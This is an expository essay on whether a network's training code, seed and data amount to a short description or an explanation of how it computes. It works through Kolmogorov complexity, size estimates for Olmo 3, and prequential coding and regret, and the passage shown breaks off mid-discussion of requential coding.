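# Training code and data as a short description of a neural network, and why it does not explain how the network computes

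## What does it mean to say that training code and data already describe a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers write a program that sets these numbers, starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time over many examples until the network does well at some task. The trained network may play Go better than any human, but the people who trained it typically do not know how it does this. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by studying the network's parts.

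In one sense, the training code and data already describe a network completely, because running the code on the data again produces the same network. The code is often short, and people wrote it. One can argue from this that interpretability has nothing left to explain. One can also argue almost the opposite, that explanations shouldn't be judged by how short they are, since the training code would then always count as the best one. Stating either argument exactly requires a few terms.

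### What goes into a network

*AlgZoo*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a collection of tiny networks that ARC has released. One of them reads ten numbers in turn and must give the position of the second largest. It has 16 internal units, or neurons. Sixteen numbers govern how each new input affects the neurons, 256 govern how the neurons affect one another from one step to the next, and 160 govern how the neurons affect the ten outputs. Training sets these 432 numbers, called the network's *weights* and written θ, and they determine what the finished network computes. Large language models have billions of weights.

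The *training code*, A, is the program that builds the network and trains it. It includes the architecture (how many neurons there are, and what connects to what) and all settings. Its core is usually one small update, which the computer repeats a huge number of times. In the notation of *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019):

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇J(θₜ, x, y)

Here x is a training example and y is its correct answer. J is the loss, a number that is large when the network answers badly. ∇J is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and η is a small step size. So each update moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

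The *dataset*, D, is the list of training examples in the order that training uses them. The order matters because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. The *seed*, s, is a short number the code uses to generate its random choices, such as the starting weights. Computers normally generate "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure, so the same seed gives the same numbers every time.

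Put together:

θ = A(D, s)

Training code, seed and dataset together make up the *recipe*, which yields the weights when run exactly. Exact repetition can be difficult in practice because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors and makes the runs drift apart. The recipe therefore has to specify the arithmetic too, which is inconvenient but possible in principle. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) formalizes this relationship without the seed, treating a learning algorithm as a computable function that takes in samples and returns weights.

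### Counting the bits

The *description length* of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it under an agreed code. If the code uses 32 bits for each weight, ARC's network has a description length of 432 × 32 = 13,824 bits. A more efficient code might need fewer bits, which is a problem if description length is meant to measure the network alone.

*Kolmogorov complexity* removes most of this freedom. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million digits of pi look patternless, but their complexity is small because a program of a few lines prints them all. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this counting argument, which shows that the chance that some program saves c bits or more on a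 random string is below 2⁻ᶜ. The chance of saving even 20 bits on a million tosses is therefore less than one in a million.

Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x. No general method can compute K(x), but the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on it. The training code and data only need to provide such a bound.

The *conditional complexity* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can also read a second string, y, which doesn't count toward the program's length. Suppose y is a record of a million coin tosses and x is the same record backwards. Then K(x) is about a million bits, but K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to reverse y.

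Weights and data stand in a similar relation. A program that receives D for free needs only the training code and the seed to produce θ, so

K(θ|D) ≤ |A| + |s| + c

where the bars denote length in bits and c is a small overhead. If the data have to be paid for as well, K(D) joins the right-hand side, and for networks trained on large collections of human text or images that term swamps the others. But not every network needs such a collection. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned from no human games at all, as Finzi and colleagues point out: it had the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, and it produced its own training games by playing. There the recipe is short even with nothing given for free.

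### Why anyone would measure an explanation by its length

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a table that records the position of a swinging pendulum every hundredth of a second for an hour. An equation and the starting conditions reproduce the whole table. This description can be short only because the motion is regular, and whoever wrote it must have found that regularity. A table of pure noise has no such short description. Brevity therefore looks like a sign that someone has understood the structure in the data.

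Interpretability researchers have built this idea into their tools. One is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the internal signals of the network under study as combinations of a few entries from a long list. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) observe that the usual training targets favour extremely long lists. They propose treating the autoencoder as a way to send the signals to someone else in compressed form, and looking for explanations that are accurate and concise. Lee Sharkey stated the preference for short explanations more bluntly in an interview with Filan (2025), *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. He said that if you designed a small network and someone offered you an equivalent account of it with more components than yours, or more complicated ones, you would accept it as an explanation, but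 a worse one. For networks that nobody designed, he thought the preferred account might likewise be "the shortest, simplest explanation for what the network is doing".

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, notes that the full list of a network's matrices could be called an algorithm but would reveal little. He therefore asks whether a program P implements a *succinct* algorithm, meaning one whose size is at most f(size of P), where f grows more slowly than its argument. Such an algorithm, together with a fixed procedure for turning it back into P, shows that P has low Kolmogorov complexity. Seiller regards having a succinct algorithm as a strong form of explainability for a neural network. He also proves that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm shrinks to zero as programs get longer, and takes this as a reason not to expect one for a generic setting of the weights.

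Given the data, the training code is a short program that produces the trained weights, whereas a typical string of the same length has no such program. But this does not provide an algorithm in Seiller's sense, because the finished network does not run the training code.

### Two arguments from one equation

The *argument from completeness* goes like this.

1. The recipe, run exactly, yields the weights: θ = A(D, s).
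2. The weights, in their architecture, fix the network's output for every possible input.
3. So the recipe fixes everything the network computes.
4. The recipe is short, if one takes the data as given, and people understand the code.
5. A complete and short description that people understand leaves nothing about its object to explain.
6. So nothing about the network is left to explain.

Specific researchers defend most of the first four steps. The idea of training as a function from samples to weights comes from the computability paper, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the low-level facts entirely define a network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and they find such networks far easier to understand through that code than through their millions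 of weights. Step 5 and the conclusion are reconstructions that go further than Lillicrap and Kording do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the inference, writing that researchers know essentially everything about a network at the level of matrix multiplications and still do not understand the system.

The *argument against brevity* starts from the same equation.

1. If brevity measures explanation, then of two accounts that both reproduce a network completely, the shorter one explains it better.
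2. For any trained network, the recipe reproduces the network completely and, with the data given, is shorter than any account of the network's parts.
3. So if brevity measures explanation, the recipe is the best explanation of every trained network.
4. The recipe does not explain how the network computes its outputs.
5. So brevity does not measure explanation.

This argument as a whole is a reconstruction, but others have made parts of it. Sharkey and Seiller come closest to the view criticized here, though neither holds it in the bare form of step 1. Sharkey wants the shortest account *of what the network is doing*, and Seiller requires that the network implement the algorithm. Finzi and colleagues make a similar argument about information rather than explanation. They observe that, by the classical measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because its weights follow from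 simple rules and a simple algorithm. They consider this plainly wrong and conclude that the measures are inadequate.

Step 2 is slightly too strong. ARC's 432 weights take up 1,728 bytes, about as much as a page of code, so for a network that small the training code and data may well be longer than the list of weights. "Every trained network" should read "every sizable trained network". The argument still holds, because nobody would accept a measure of explanation that worked only on very small networks.

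Both arguments assume that if a short and complete description is enough for an explanation, then the training code and data explain the network. The argument from completeness accepts that such a description is enough and concludes that the network needs no further explanation. The argument against brevity finds that conclusion absurd, because it takes as a premise that the code and data leave the network's computation unexplained, and so it denies that such a description is enough. The two arguments cannot both be sound, because the conclusion of the first contradicts this premise.

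Both arguments can still be unsound, however, and the argument against brevity is weakest in its last line. Its premises imply only that brevity *alone* does not measure explanation. Length might still be a good way to rank accounts that have already passed some other test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take roughly this position. They remark that a zip file is shorter than the file it encodes, and that it is not obvious that anyone understands the contents better for having it. In their view, explanations are compressions that help someone understand, which leaves open what the other test should be.

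### Specifying a thing and saying how it works

To *specify* an object is to give enough information to reproduce it exactly. To explain how it works is to identify its parts, what each one does, and how they produce the result together. People confuse the two because, for most familiar things, the same description does both. For example, an engineer's drawings let a factory build a pump and let a mechanic see why it pumps.

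A short description can specify a mathematical object completely and still leave questions about it unanswered. For example, a short program specifies every digit of pi, and so determines whether pi is *normal*, which means roughly that every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* lists the normality of pi among the phenomena for which people consider a proof out of reach.

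Interpretability researchers want a *mechanistic explanation* of a network, which is an account of how the parts of the finished network produce its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require such an account to follow the causes step by step from beginning to end, with no gaps. The training code and data also describe a chain of causes, but that chain runs from the examples to the weights. It belongs to a *historical explanation*, an account of how the network came to have its weights. A mechanistic explanation begins with the finished weights and an input.

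ARC's network gives a sense of what a mechanistic explanation looks like. By inspecting the weights, ARC's researchers found that one neuron approximately holds the largest number the network had read up to the previous step (or zero, if all were negative), and that another holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds that maximum, if it does. Their sum is a running maximum. Three more neurons hold similar quantities, including some maxima that leave out one input, which are useful for finding the second-largest number. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the analysis did not get much further. Although the task can be stated in one sentence and the researchers have all 432 weights, they still count the network among those they have failed to fully understand.

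## How short is the description once the data are counted?

The simplest program that prints a trained network's weights contains them as a list, together with a command to print the list. So

K(θ) ≤ |θ| + c

where c covers the command. Finzi and colleagues define K with programs that also encode their own length, so c must include a record of where the list ends, but that takes only a few dozen bits even for a list of 100 billion bits.

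Another program contains the whole recipe. It begins as the shortest program that prints the dataset, and then trains a network on the result:

K(θ) ≤ |A| + |s| + K(D) + c

If the data are free, K(D) drops out, which leaves the conditional bound from before:

K(θ|D) ≤ |A| + |s| + c

Listing the weights and running the whole recipe each give an upper bound on K(θ), so only the smaller bound is informative. Which bound is smaller depends on how much data the developers used.

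### The sizes for one language model

Working out the bounds for a real network requires published weights, code and data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes all three for its Olmo language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with about 7 billion weights, trained in a 16-bit number format. At 16 bits each, a plain list of the weights takes 7 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, or 14 gigabytes.

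The training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The main stage of training used 5.93 trillion tokens, a stage of selected high-quality text added 100 billion, and a stage with long documents added 50 billion. The total for the base model, before any tuning for conversation, is about 6.08 trillion. The developers' pool of web text has 8.14 trillion tokens in 36.5 trillion bytes, or about 4.5 bytes per token. At that rate, the training text takes up 27 trillion bytes, or 2.2 × 10¹⁴ bits. K(D) is smaller because text can be compressed. A good language model can compress English text to roughly one bit per byte, an eighth of its raw size, which is accurate enough for a rough estimate.

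It is harder to say where the training code ends, because Ai2's training program relies on PyTorch, a large software library, and on a compiler and specially written routines for graphics processors. As deliberately high guesses, suppose that the program alone takes 10 megabytes, or about 200,000 lines, and that the software it relies on brings the total to a gigabyte. The code also includes the training settings, even unusual ones. For example, the developers planned the step sizes for 5 trillion tokens and then stretched the second half of the schedule to cover the rest of the data. A change like that takes only a line or two of code.

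| What one has to write down | Bits | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Seed | 64 | almost nothing |
| Training program alone (assumed 10 MB) | 8 × 10⁷ | 1/1,400 |
| Program and all supporting software (assumed 1 GB) | 8 × 10⁹ | 1/14 |
| Training text, uncompressed | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1,900 |
| Training text, one bit per byte | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 240 |

The recipe is more than two hundred times longer than the list of weights if the data are counted. If the data are taken as given, the recipe is at least 14 times shorter than the list, and about 1,400 times shorter without the supporting software.

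The figure of 240 may be too high, because some documents occur several times in the training text and each repeat adds almost no bits to the description. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any category of text more than about four to seven times. But even if every document appeared seven times, the distinct text would still take 35 times as many bits as the weights. To make the recipe as short as the list of weights, someone would have to compress the training text to one bit per 240 bytes, or about one bit per forty words.

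Most language models are in the same position. At one bit per byte, a training token takes about 4.5 bits and a weight takes 16, so the data take more bits than the weights once there are more than about 3.6 tokens per weight. The Chinchilla rule, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, is about 20 tokens per weight. Olmo 3 had almost 870. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents a newer suite of five open models. The largest has 2.7 billion weights and was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per weight.

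The smallest Olmicro model has 275 million weights, which take 4.4 × 10⁹ bits. The code alone is longer than that if it includes a gigabyte of supporting software. Most people wouldn't count this software, since it exists anyway and is used for every network. Leaving it out amounts to measuring Kolmogorov complexity, K, in a programming language with PyTorch built in. That choice changes K by at most a constant, but for one small network the constant can be large enough to change which description is shorter.

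So "short" in both arguments about the recipe means short *given the data*. This weakens the argument from completeness, because the recipe is complete only if it includes the data, which make it long. The training code is short and people understand it, but it yields no weights on its own. Unless something justifies not counting the data, the argument has no description of Olmo 3 that is complete, short and understood. Counting the data also weakens the argument against brevity, because the plain list of weights is then shorter than the recipe.

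### Datasets that a short program can generate

This changes when K(D) is small, as it was for AlphaZero, which produced its own training games. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) study a simpler case. They draw n whole numbers at random between 1 and N and label each one as prime or not prime. An eight-line program can produce the labels by multiplying every pair of numbers from 2 up to the input and checking whether any product equals the input. Given the numbers, the description of a million labels is therefore no longer than the description of a thousand.

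The numbers themselves are still random, and a million random numbers below 2⁴⁰ take about 40 million bits. But if a pseudorandom generator replaced the random draws, or if the dataset used every number up to N in order, a few hundred bytes of code would produce the entire dataset. The whole recipe, including the data, would then be short, and the weights would have low complexity in absolute terms, however many gigabytes they filled.

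A network can also have a short description that doesn't involve training. Chatterjee and Sudijono define a simple programming language and prove that any program in it can be converted into a network that gives the same output for every input up to N. The length of the network's description grows at most in proportion to L³V² ln B, where L is the number of statements in the program, V is the number of variables and B is the largest value that any variable takes. The description is short because the conversion produces weights with many repeated patterns. An ordinary training run on the same data might produce quite different weights, whose only short description would be the training code and data.

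Language models now get some of their training data this way too. Ettinger and colleagues further trained several versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and the training system scores the attempt. The recipe generates these attempts as training data, so a description only needs to include the problems and the means of scoring them. It still has to include the trillions of tokens used to train the base model.

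### What the weights share with the data

Suppose someone wants to describe both the dataset and the weights. They can describe the dataset first and then use it to describe the weights, or start with the weights and use them to describe the dataset. *Symmetry of information* is the theorem that the order makes almost no difference:

K(D) + K(θ|D) ≈ K(θ) + K(D|θ)

The two sides differ by at most a small multiple of the logarithm of the lengths, which for Olmo 3 would be on the order of a hundred bits. Rearranging gives

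K(θ) − K(θ|D) ≈ K(D) − K(D|θ)

The left side is the number of bits saved in describing the weights if one has the data, and the right side is the number saved in describing the data if one has the weights. Since the two are nearly equal, both can be treated as the information that the weights and the data share, written I(θ:D).

A deterministic recipe makes K(θ|D) small, so

I(θ:D) ≥ K(θ) − |A| − |s| − c

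The weights share all their information with the data except for what fits into the code and the seed. If K(θ) for Olmo 3 is near its upper bound of 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, the 10-megabyte training program accounts for less than 0.1% of it.

The shared information also has an upper limit, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* for training inputs drawn at random. The weights determine the encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into an internal representation. On average, the encoder therefore can't share more information with the training inputs than it takes to describe the weights. For Olmo 3, a limit of 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits is about 0.4 percent of the size of the compressed training text, so the weights can't contain most of the data, even if nearly everything in them depends on it.

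The weights share information with the data in this sense if they depend on it in any way, even through patterns too intricate for anyone to recognize. They don't have to contain passages of text. The theorem also doesn't account for computing time. Finzi and colleagues point out that order matters in practice, since language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, and cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute in one direction and hard to undo.

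### The seed and the accidents of a run

A 64-bit seed lets the recipe specify an enormous number of random choices. Each of Olmo 3's 7 billion weights needs a starting value, and a value drawn from a bell curve in a 16-bit format contains about ten bits of randomness. If developers took these values from a truly random source, such as electrical noise, the recipe would have to list them all, which would take about 7 × 10¹⁰ bits. The recipe would then be only about a third shorter than the list of finished weights, even without counting the data.

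Shuffling the data raises the same issue. The main stage of training has about 720 million sequences of 8,192 tokens, and a truly random order for them takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits to write down. An order computed from the seed takes no extra bits, and if D is given without counting its bits, the order is included with it.

Yet a truly random source should make no practical difference to how good the network is. By cryptographers' definition, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that makes random choices. If the program took measurably longer with pseudorandom numbers, its running time would distinguish them from random ones, and the generator wouldn't meet the definition. Similarly, if pseudorandom starting weights reliably led to worse networks,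 one could distinguish them from random ones by training a network and scoring it. The generators in machine-learning software don't generally aim for cryptographic strength, but they seem to work well enough.

So one could train two equally good networks on the same data, one from a seed and one from electrical noise, and their shortest known descriptions might differ by 70 billion bits. It would be strange to conclude that people understand the first network far better. (Different seeds can also lead to different behaviour, but the length of the seed gives no hint of that.)

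Rounding causes more trouble than randomness. The format that Ettinger and colleagues used for training, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 again leaves 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258, so the result depends on the order of addition. Processors often keep running sums in a more precise format, which reduces these discrepancies but doesn't remove them.

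The order of addition can depend on the number of processors, how they divide the work, and the compiler, which may rearrange operations. Specifying the arithmetic therefore requires specifying the exact version of every piece of software. Naming Ai2's training software, Olmo-core, wouldn't be enough, because Ai2 introduced a redesigned version, Olmo-core 3, in October 2026.

Specifying the version numbers, the layout of the machines and a rule for the order of addition in advance takes few bits compared with a gigabyte of software. Recording their effects afterwards could take more bits than listing the weights themselves. At about 4 million tokens per update, the main stage of Olmo 3's training took some 1.4 million updates. Suppose that in each update, variations in timing changed the rounding of one weight in a million. Recording which 7,000 weights changed, and in which direction, would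 take about 160,000 bits per update, or about 2 × 10¹¹ bits for the whole run. That is roughly twice the length of the list of weights.

The equation θ = A(D, s) therefore holds only for a repeatable training run, and may well not hold for the weights that Ai2 released. Ettinger and colleagues describe the published training mixes as reconstructions of the data they sampled during training, although the mixes include all the tokens. They also mention restarts after crashes in training the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights. Anyone who ran the public recipe would probably get a similar network with different weights. The tiny bound on K(θ|D) therefore applies to an idealized training run. This is not a serious problem for the philosophical arguments, because Ai2 could have made the run repeatable and nobody would understand the resulting network any better.

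### Is it fair to leave the data out?

In supervised learning, a network learns to give the right label for each input. Researchers commonly leave the inputs out of the description length because the aim is to learn how the labels depend on them, and Yang and colleagues do the same. They imagine that Alice sends the labels to Bob, and that both already have the inputs, the architecture, the starting weights, and the training method with its settings. Once Bob has all the labels, he can repeat the training and get the same weights as Alice without her sending them.

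This precedent gives the recipe little support. Alice and Bob already have the training code, so only the labels add to their description length, whereas K(θ|D) counts the code and takes the labels as given. In a language model, the label at each position is the next token of the text, so the labels are practically the whole dataset. Under the convention of supervised learning, nearly all of the dataset would therefore count toward the description length.

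A better reason to leave the data out is that many networks can be trained on one dataset. With Olmicro, Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals while the five models trained. If the checkpoints are spread evenly over the five sizes, listing them all takes about 3 × 10¹³ bits. The training text of the largest model takes about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits at one bit per byte, and the recipe produces every checkpoint along the way. So if the smaller models learned from parts of the same text, the recipe is slightly shorter than the list even when the recipe includes the data. The length of the data per network keeps falling as people train more networks on them. Someone comparing these networks can reasonably treat the text as given and ask how the networks differ.

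One can make the description of anything short by choosing what to take as given. K(x|x) is close to zero for every x, but a string does not explain itself. Taking the dataset as given assumes slightly less than taking the weights as given, but by symmetry of information the dataset contains nearly all the information in the weights.

An explanation also normally relies on background that its audience already knows. Nobody knows the training text of Olmo 3, which would take about 35,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Ai2 notes that researchers often can't even look at a network's training data or code, because they have only the final weights. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* contrasts the K2 Horizon models, which came with their training data, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't disclose theirs. An explanation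 has to be available to the person who wants it, but K(θ|D) is the same number whether or not anyone can see D.

Whether to count the data depends on what one wants to know. It is right to leave the text out when measuring how much the engineers specified beyond it, which is a few megabytes of code. But an explanation of why the network answers a question as it does can't leave the text out, because the answer may depend on a fact the network memorized from it.

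## How many bits of the data end up in the weights, and does that number explain anything?

If a network memorizes a fact from its training data, its weights must hold some information about that fact. The shared information I(θ:D) measures all such information in bits, but no general method can compute it. Researchers instead use the record of a training run to estimate a similar quantity, the number of bits one person would need to send the training labels to another.

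### Sending labels instead of weights

Suppose again that Alice and Bob both have the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and nothing helps Bob guess, each label takes log₂ K bits, so 4,000 yes-or-no labels take 4,000 bits.

A network can help because it outputs a probability for every possible label. If Alice and Bob have the same network, she can send a label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A label with p = 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with p = 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with p = 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. (Fractions of a bit are possible because the code packs many labels together.) The usual loss for such a network is this same number of bits, so training a network to predict better also shortens Alice's message.

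But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained network. In a *two-part code*, she sends him the weights first and then the labels, which takes

L(θ) − log₂ Q_θ(Y|X)

bits in total. L(θ) is the number of bits for the weights, and Q_θ(Y|X) is the probability that the network gives to the whole list of labels Y for the inputs X. Alice chooses the weights that make the total smallest. She can save bits by rounding them, but the network then predicts less well and the labels cost more. For neural networks the first term is usually enormous. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, which is far more than most sets of labels take without any network.

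The *prequential code* avoids sending weights. The name, short for "predictive sequential", comes from an approach to statistics that Philip Dawid proposed in 1984. Alice and Bob agree on the training code and the seed and divide the examples into blocks. They then proceed as follows.

1. Alice sends the labels of the first block without using a trained network.
2. Alice and Bob each train a network on the first block. They use the same code, seed and labels, so they get the same weights.
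3. Alice encodes the labels of the second block with this network's predictions. Bob has the same network, so he can decode them.
4. Both train on the first two blocks together, Alice encodes the third block with the result, and they continue in this way to the end.
5. Bob now has every label. He trains on the full dataset and gets Alice's final weights.

Alice never sends any weights, and Bob needs computing time but no extra bits for the last training run. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) therefore describes the code as a program that encodes the data and the final model jointly. The code requires exactly repeatable training. If rounding errors made the two networks differ, Bob could decode a label wrongly, and everything after it would be wrong too.

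Suppose there are four blocks of 1,000 yes-or-no labels.

| Block | Network that encodes it | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | trained on block 1 | 0.6 | 600 |
| 3 | trained on blocks 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 400 |
| 4 | trained on blocks 1 to 3 | 0.3 | 300 |
| All | | | 2,300 |

If Bob had started with the final network, which was trained on all four blocks, Alice could have sent him all 4,000 labels in 400 bits instead of 2,300. The difference of 1,900 bits is the *regret*.

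These 1,900 bits seem to be the part of the message that went into the weights. With a two-part code, Alice would send L(θ) bits for the weights and then 400 bits for the labels, which would be shorter than the 2,300-bit message only if the weights took fewer than 1,900 bits. That is enough for 59 weights at 32 bits each. Symmetry of information also suggests subtracting, because the complexity of the weights is roughly the complexity of the labels and weights together (at most about 2,300 bits) minus the complexity of the labels given the weights (at most about 400).

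The 1,900 bits is an estimate of the weights' share, not an upper bound, because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, the difference between two upper bounds is not itself an upper bound. If a better code could use the weights to send the labels in 100 bits, and nothing could shorten the 2,300, the weights' share would be 2,200 bits. The 2,300 is an upper bound, since a message of that length gives Bob both the labels and the weights.

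### What the labels cost with real networks

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied the prequential code to deep learning. They compared several ways to send the labels of two standard image datasets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten categories). The table gives their results in thousands of bits.

| Way of sending the labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
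|---|---|---|
| No network | 199 | 166 |
| Weights first, 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights first, compressed | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

On CIFAR-10, sending the weights as a plain list takes more than 2,500 times as many bits as sending the labels without a network. By this measure, deep networks don't compress their training labels at all. The figures for sending the weights first come from other researchers' networks and leave out the bits needed for the labels. With the prequential code and a network that classifies 93% of new photographs correctly, the labels take about a quarter as many bits as they do without a network.

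The code is still somewhat longer than it needs to be. A large network that has seen only a few examples tends to make confident mistakes, which take many bits to encode. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Alice would have had to send 5,000 labels before her message became shorter than one sent without a network. Blier and Ollivier reduced the total from 45,300 to 34,600 bits by letting her choose a different network for each block, such as a simpler one at the beginning. Specifying the choice takes very few bits.

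They also suggested reading the regret as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data. But the total leaves out the training code, which Alice and Bob must both have before she sends anything. The 4,100 bits for MNIST are only about 500 bytes, and the saving over using no network is about 24,000 bytes. A compact training program might fit into 24,000 bytes, but the software libraries it relies on would not. Alice and Bob also have to agree on the program before she looks at the labels, because otherwise she could write the labels into the program and send nothing.

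### Does the regret bound the description length of the weights?

The prequential message encodes only labels, not weights. Yang and colleagues try to explain with a theorem in what sense it still contains a description of the weights.

In the theorem, the inputs X are fixed and the labels Y vary at random, as they would if someone collected the labels again. Different labels can lead to different weights. Let T(θ|X) be the probability that training produces the weights θ. Someone who knew these probabilities could encode the weights in −log₂ T(θ|X) bits. The theorem states that, on average over datasets, the regret is at least as large as this description length.

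If training is deterministic, the inputs and labels fix the weights, so the weights cost zero further bits once Bob has the labels. This is the equation θ = A(D, s) again. It follows that

description length of θ = (bits for the labels) − (bits still needed for the labels once θ is known)

where both terms on the right assume the best possible code. The regret has the same form, but with practical codes in place of the best ones. In the example, the 2,300 bits of the prequential code replace the first term, and the 400 bits that the final network needs replace the second. The first replacement can only make the result larger on average, because no code beats the best one. For the regret to be an upper bound, the second replacement mustn't make the result too small. The theorem therefore assumes that

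Q_θ(Y|X) ≥ T(Y|X, θ)

for every possible dataset. In words, the network must give the training labels at least as high a probability as they have for someone who knows the weights and how training produces them. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when many different sets of labels lead to the same weights and the network fits its training labels well. They expect it to fail if the network fits badly, or if it memorizes so thoroughly that the weights all but identify the labels. They add that nobody can check the condition directly, because T has no usable formula for a real network.

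A more serious problem is that the condition can hold only if the network's code is exactly as good as the best code given the weights. Someone who knows the weights can always run the network and use its predictions, so the best code is at least as good as the network's, on average. The condition requires the network's code to be at least as good as the best code. For example, suppose two sets of labels are equally likely and lead to the same weights. Each then has probability 1/2 given the weights, so the condition requires the network to give each at least 1/2. A network that fits one set well, giving it a probability near 1, must give the other a probability near 0, so the condition fails even though a good fit was supposed to make it plausible.

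A weaker bound holds without that condition. If the labels determine the weights, describing the weights can't take more bits than describing the labels. The average description length of the weights is therefore at most the average length of the whole prequential message, or 2,300 bits if the example is typical. If a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, encoding those labels with the trained network takes almost no bits. The regret is then nearly as long as the whole message, so it is nearly an upper bound too.

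This bound can still be far too high, as with Chatterjee and Sudijono's prime numbers. Each number determines its own label, so given the inputs, the best code needs zero bits for the labels and zero bits for the weights. But Alice and Bob don't have that code. They only have a network that has to learn to recognize primes, and its many mistakes will add a lot of bits to the message. Nearly all of the regret then consists of extra bits they send because they don't know the rule.

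The theorem also covers training with truly random choices, such as starting weights drawn from electrical noise. The weights then contain randomness that has nothing to do with the labels, and Yang and colleagues subtract it by an argument called *bits-back*. Instead of tossing coins to choose the starting weights, Alice can use the bits of another file that she wants to send anyway. Once Bob has the labels and the final weights, he can in principle work out which bits she used, and so he receives the other file as well. Those bits shouldn't count toward the number needed to send the weights. The same argument removes the 70 billion bits of difference between an Olmo 3 that starts from a seed and one that starts from noise, since neither network learned more from the data than the other.

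### Regret and performance on new examples

A small number of bits might explain why a network with millions of weights works on examples it has never seen, which is a separate question from how it computes. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on parts of CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, varying the number of layers, the seed and several training settings. They compared the regret with the *generalization gap*, which is how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples. The correlation was 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.9 on CIFAR-100 (a correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line). For an older estimate of the information in the weights, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors.

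Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, but a length can't be negative. Strong penalties on large weights had kept these networks from learning even a quarter of their training labels, so the final networks needed more bits to encode the labels than the prequential code did.

One would expect a strong correlation between the regret and the gap in loss even if the regret measured nothing about the weights. Divided by the number of labels, the regret is the average cost of a label before training on it, minus the average cost of a training label under the final network. The gap in loss is the average cost of a new label under the final network, minus the same amount. The two costs before the subtraction are also similar, because a label that Alice hasn't sent yet is a new example for the network that encodes it. In these experiments, networks that had already trained on at least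 two fifths of the data encoded half of all the labels.

Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about test errors from their theorem, but it doesn't rule anything out. In the version for deterministic training, the guarantee has to allow for outcomes with a probability as low as one divided by the number of ways to split the examples into training and test sets. A random split in which the network gets every test example wrong is at least that likely, so the guarantee is consistent with that result.

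### Shorter codes for language models

Listing Olmo 3's weights takes 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, and its training text has about 6 trillion tokens, each of which counts as a label. If each token took on average just 0.02 more bits to encode during training than at the end, the regret is longer than the list of weights. The real difference was very probably greater, since a language model's loss keeps falling slowly for most of a long run.

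This happens because learning is slow. Suppose a simple rule saves one bit every time it applies, and a network needs 1,000 cases to learn it. The regret then includes about 1,000 bits for a rule that might take 20 bits to write down.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) describes a code that avoids much of this waste. Alice trains one network, the teacher, on real text. She and Bob each have a copy of a second network, the student, and use a shared seed to generate the same numbered samples of text from it. Alice picks samples so that, overall, they look as if the teacher had written them, and sends Bob only their numbers. Bob regenerates the chosen samples and trains his copy of the student on them. When the two networks' predictions agree, almost any sample will do, so its number takes very few bits. Alice therefore uses bits only for the difference between the two networks'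 predictions, and doesn't have to encode the unpredictable details of the real text.

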